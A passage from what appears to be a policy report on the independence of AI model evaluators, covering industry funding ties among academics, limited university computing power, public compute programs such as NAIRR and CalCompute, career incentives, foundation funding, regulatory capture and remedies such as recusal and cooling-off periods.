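| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors at four universities | A grant or award at any time from 14 companies | 52% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla, wider definition | 148 professors at the same universities | Also student funding or any past work for the companies | 84% |
| *The Elephant in the Room* | Professors with papers at ACL 2022 | Past industry grants or awards | 66% |
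| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals | An author funded by, employed by or working with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the previous three to five years | 49% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |

The shares vary so much mainly because the definitions differ. A professor who did a summer internship at Google in 2005 counts under the widest definition, though the internship probably has no effect on her opinion of a Google model today. The Commission's 12-month look-back for evaluators would exclude it. At the other extreme, Gnewuch and Ruas count a paper by three professors with company grants only if the paper acknowledges the grants.

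European regulators may find it easier than American ones to recruit professors who haven't received industry money. In the ACL sample, 38% of European professors had received such money, compared with 72% of American professors. The gap was much smaller among students, at 65% in Europe and 81% in America, so the gap among professors may narrow as these students become professors.

Researchers often leave these ties out of their papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that a reader could identify a company tie in only 20% of the articles, although 49% had one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. Public records are also incomplete. They showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor of these papers, according to the team's comparison with the editors' CVs. A supervisor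 should therefore ask candidates directly for a full funding history.

The team found no tie for 79% of the authors in that study. But the best-known authors, those with six or more papers in these journals, almost always had one. A supervisor that recruits by scientific reputation, as the EU did for its panel, will therefore tend to pick people with ties.

### Do the ties change the findings?

None of these counts shows that company money changed a result. Abdalla and Abdalla say they are not questioning individual professors' integrity and cannot prove that companies intend to influence anyone. They are worried because of what happened with tobacco. The industry's research council gave independent scientists hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and a company's lawyers later showed jurors the list of universities it had supported. Much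 of the science was good, but the money still drew attention away from the health effects of smoking.

Research on social media shows some evidence of a similar pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles with company ties were unusually common in work on why people share false headlines and unusually rare in work on how platforms themselves behave. A platform might well prefer the first subject because it puts the responsibility on users. But the companies may have funded people who already studied it, and the team acknowledges that it cannot show that money redirected anyone. They also cite evidence from many other fields that company-linked studies leaned towards the results the company wanted. These findings are a good reason to be careful with AI research, though they don't measure the effect there.

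Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This difference doesn't show whether company funding affects researchers' independence, because companies may choose stronger researchers, or their money may pay for better experiments.

A more convincing study would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and check whether their topics and conclusions later diverged. For this, the companies would have to release the names of unsuccessful applicants. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests an easier step, making companies register their experiments and get ethical approval beforehand. Outsiders could then see how many studies a company had started but never published.

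### What a university can compute

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics with any access to advanced chips typically have between one and eight. Princeton announced in 2024 it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, which put it among the best-equipped universities in the world. The same week, Meta announced it would buy 350,000 of the same chips.

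An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. To train a model up to the EU's threshold for systemic risk, Princeton's whole cluster would need:

10²⁵ ÷ (300 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2.6 years

California's threshold is ten times higher and would take 26 years. Meta's 350,000 chips could in principle reach it in eight days.

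Evaluators rarely need to train a frontier model. Running one takes far less computing power, but still sometimes more than a single laboratory has. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory would need ten chips just to load the model. It could compress the weights to fit on fewer chips, but then it would be testing a slightly different model.

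A laboratory that tests a model through a programming interface doesn't need its own chips, but it has to pay for its use of the model. The METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in one investigation. That is roughly three and a half times the average salary of an American computer science professor, which Klyman and colleagues put at $113,000. Free credits from the company would cover this expense, but they would also create a financial tie that the laboratory would have to declare.

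Klyman and colleagues wrote their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which would probably benefit from the public investment they recommend. But the gap in computing power is so wide that the case for public computing hardly depends on their judgement. They cite Switzerland, whose national supercomputing centre makes more than 10,000 H100 chips available to academics.

### Two public alternatives

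The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American effort to give researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF, but that figure doesn't show how many of them tested a frontier model or how much computing power each one got.

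The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and the foundation is now making it permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The money pays for coordination, a website and user support, but not for research or new computers, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

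Much of what NAIRR offers comes from more than 25 private partners. They include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). Applying through NAIRR is better than asking a company for credits directly, because the researcher doesn't have to negotiate with the company. But she could still end up testing OpenAI's models with resources that OpenAI donated and could stop donating.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, had delivered no computing power by December 2026. SB 53 called for a consortium to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the state could not appoint the consortium's 14 members until the legislature provided money, and the 2026 budget left CalCompute out. A community group then organised its own consortium with the state agency's approval. This consortium includes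 researchers from seven California universities and is mapping the computing power that the state's institutions already have, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026).

*Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some California colleges are setting up their own data centres. They are designing alternatives to ChatGPT, which is a different task from testing such a system.

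On 16 November, the experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for stronger safety measures recommended building CalCompute, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced models. They proposed funding it with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. But no California law yet requires companies to hire an auditor. Even with audits, a 5% surcharge would raise $10 million a year only if companies spent $200 million on them. The experts also want audits to be compulsory, and the surcharge makes much more sense if the legislature adopts both proposals.

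### Where the people go

In 2011, new AI PhD graduates were as likely to join a university as a company. By 2020, nearly 70% went to companies, according to Klyman and colleagues. They put total pay for research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000, about three times the average professor's salary. Many people also move to companies for the computing power, which determines which experiments they can run.

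Career prospects affect evaluations even if no money changes hands. A doctoral student who tests a company's model in her third year may be applying for a job there in her fifth. She could help the company without falsifying anything, by describing a serious flaw as a "limitation" or choosing a topic that interests the company and won't embarrass it.

Professors can acquire the same interest while keeping their university posts. They can spend a year's leave at a company or start their own, as Fei-Fei Li did with World Labs before she co-led the California report. Those who take leave may return with shares in the company and keep them for years.

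Another of the report's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later joined Anthropic, which endorsed the resulting law, SB 53, and must comply with it. The group published its final report in June 2025, and in January 2026 Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission. In August Anthropic appointed him its first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

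There is no evidence that Cuéllar expected either post while he was advising the state. His role in a report published after he joined Anthropic is more awkward. In November the Carnegie Endowment, which he had led until July, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), on how California should implement SB 53. Cuéllar is one of its 13 authors. Anyone using it to decide how strictly to apply the law should know that he works for Anthropic.

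### Foundations as funders

Private foundations pay for much of the AI safety work that companies and governments don't. For many years the largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI about $5.5 million to get started in 2016.

Foundations don't sell AI models, so an evaluator who relies on their grants can publish unfavorable findings without upsetting a customer. Their donors may still have commercial interests. Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt have all funded AI research or safety groups, and all three invested in Anthropic in 2021. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report by The Intercept that Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should support.

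Critics mostly object to the foundations' influence on priorities. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellowships that placed AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. The critics it quoted thought this drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. Supporters reply that the catastrophic risks were neglected, and that someone had to pay for the work before governments took an interest. That reply is stronger now than in 2023 because of the summer's break-ins.

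The critics still have a point, because if six safety groups depend on one foundation, a supervisor that consults all six may mistake what are mostly the funder's interests for a consensus.

### Capture, and who guards against it

Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and get it run for their own benefit. Each company has a lot to gain from a lenient rule, while the harm to any one member of the public is usually too small to be worth fighting over. Capture seldom requires bribes, because an agency can come to share companies' views when it relies on them for information and its staff hope to work for them.

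In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a dilemma in preventing regulatory capture. Regulation works best when officials have some discretion and deal with the same companies repeatedly, because each side can then reward the other for cooperating. The same conditions make capture easier. A government can rotate its officials or take away their discretion, but it then loses the cooperation too.

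Tripartism is a proposed solution that brings a public-interest group into regulation as a third party. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with a company, and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. A company that wanted a soft deal would have to win over both the regulator and the group.

Ayres and Braithwaite realised that companies might capture the group too, or that a zealous group might block sensible compromises. They propose letting other groups compete for its place, so that a tougher group can replace one that becomes lenient.

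Competition of this kind would be weak in frontier AI because few organisations can judge a model evaluation, and several of them share funders or need the same companies' permission to see a model. No supervisor has given an outside group all three powers. The EU's scientific panel comes closest, but it depends on the AI Office for documents and cannot prosecute.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General shortlisted candidates and the member states appointed the panel. It receives money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth.

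When the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). The panel named its donors, but the researchers found no statement of the amounts or of any conditions attached to the money, and no declarations of individual members' interests like those the EU's panel has. They say these omissions are not evidence of capture.

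The critics also object to what the experts wrote. They point out that the panel relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. The report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than existing harms, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Although the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements, the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point.

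The panel has a reasonable defence on some of this. Nobody outside the companies has much evidence about unreleased models, so the panel could hardly describe the frontier without using the companies' evidence. Its emphasis on catastrophic risk may also reflect the members' honest judgement of what matters most, but readers can't tell because the panel didn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics. Explaining this would take little effort and would answer the criticism better than a list of donors.

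Tucker and colleagues disclose their own interests. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives money from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation.

### What would help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but the figures from social media research show how badly it works when nobody checks. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that journals could audit past papers for missing declarations, and a supervisor could do the same for the experts it appoints. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only identifies the problem, and would prefer to end or severely restrict financial relationships between companies and academics. By their broadest count, a strict ban that covered past ties would exclude 84% of the professors whose records they could check.

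Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision, is less drastic. It suits cases where one of many experts has a tie to the company under review, but someone else has to enforce it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with industry ties had handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, when they should have passed them to a colleague. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee to apply the rules at the UN.

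A cooling-off period deals with future jobs, which a declaration of past interests can't cover. Its length matters. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's staff 14 months after the California report came out, so a 12-month ban would not have prevented that. It could have delayed his appointment to the trust, seven months after the report, if it covered unsalaried or part-time roles as well as jobs. A two-year ban would have covered both moves, but that is a lot to ask of someone who advised a government once, and even more of a new PhD with few other employers to choose from. Supervisors could reasonably reserve long bans for people whose work can lead to a fine or an order, and pay them while they wait.

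Changing who chooses the expert may help more than any of these. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. A company would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

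Pooled funding applies the same idea to research. Tucker and colleagues recommend it for the UN panel, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. Britain's Alignment Project already mixes company contributions with public money, but the companies give voluntarily and could stop. A compulsory levy like California's proposed surcharge would prevent that, provided the state also decided which researchers received the money.
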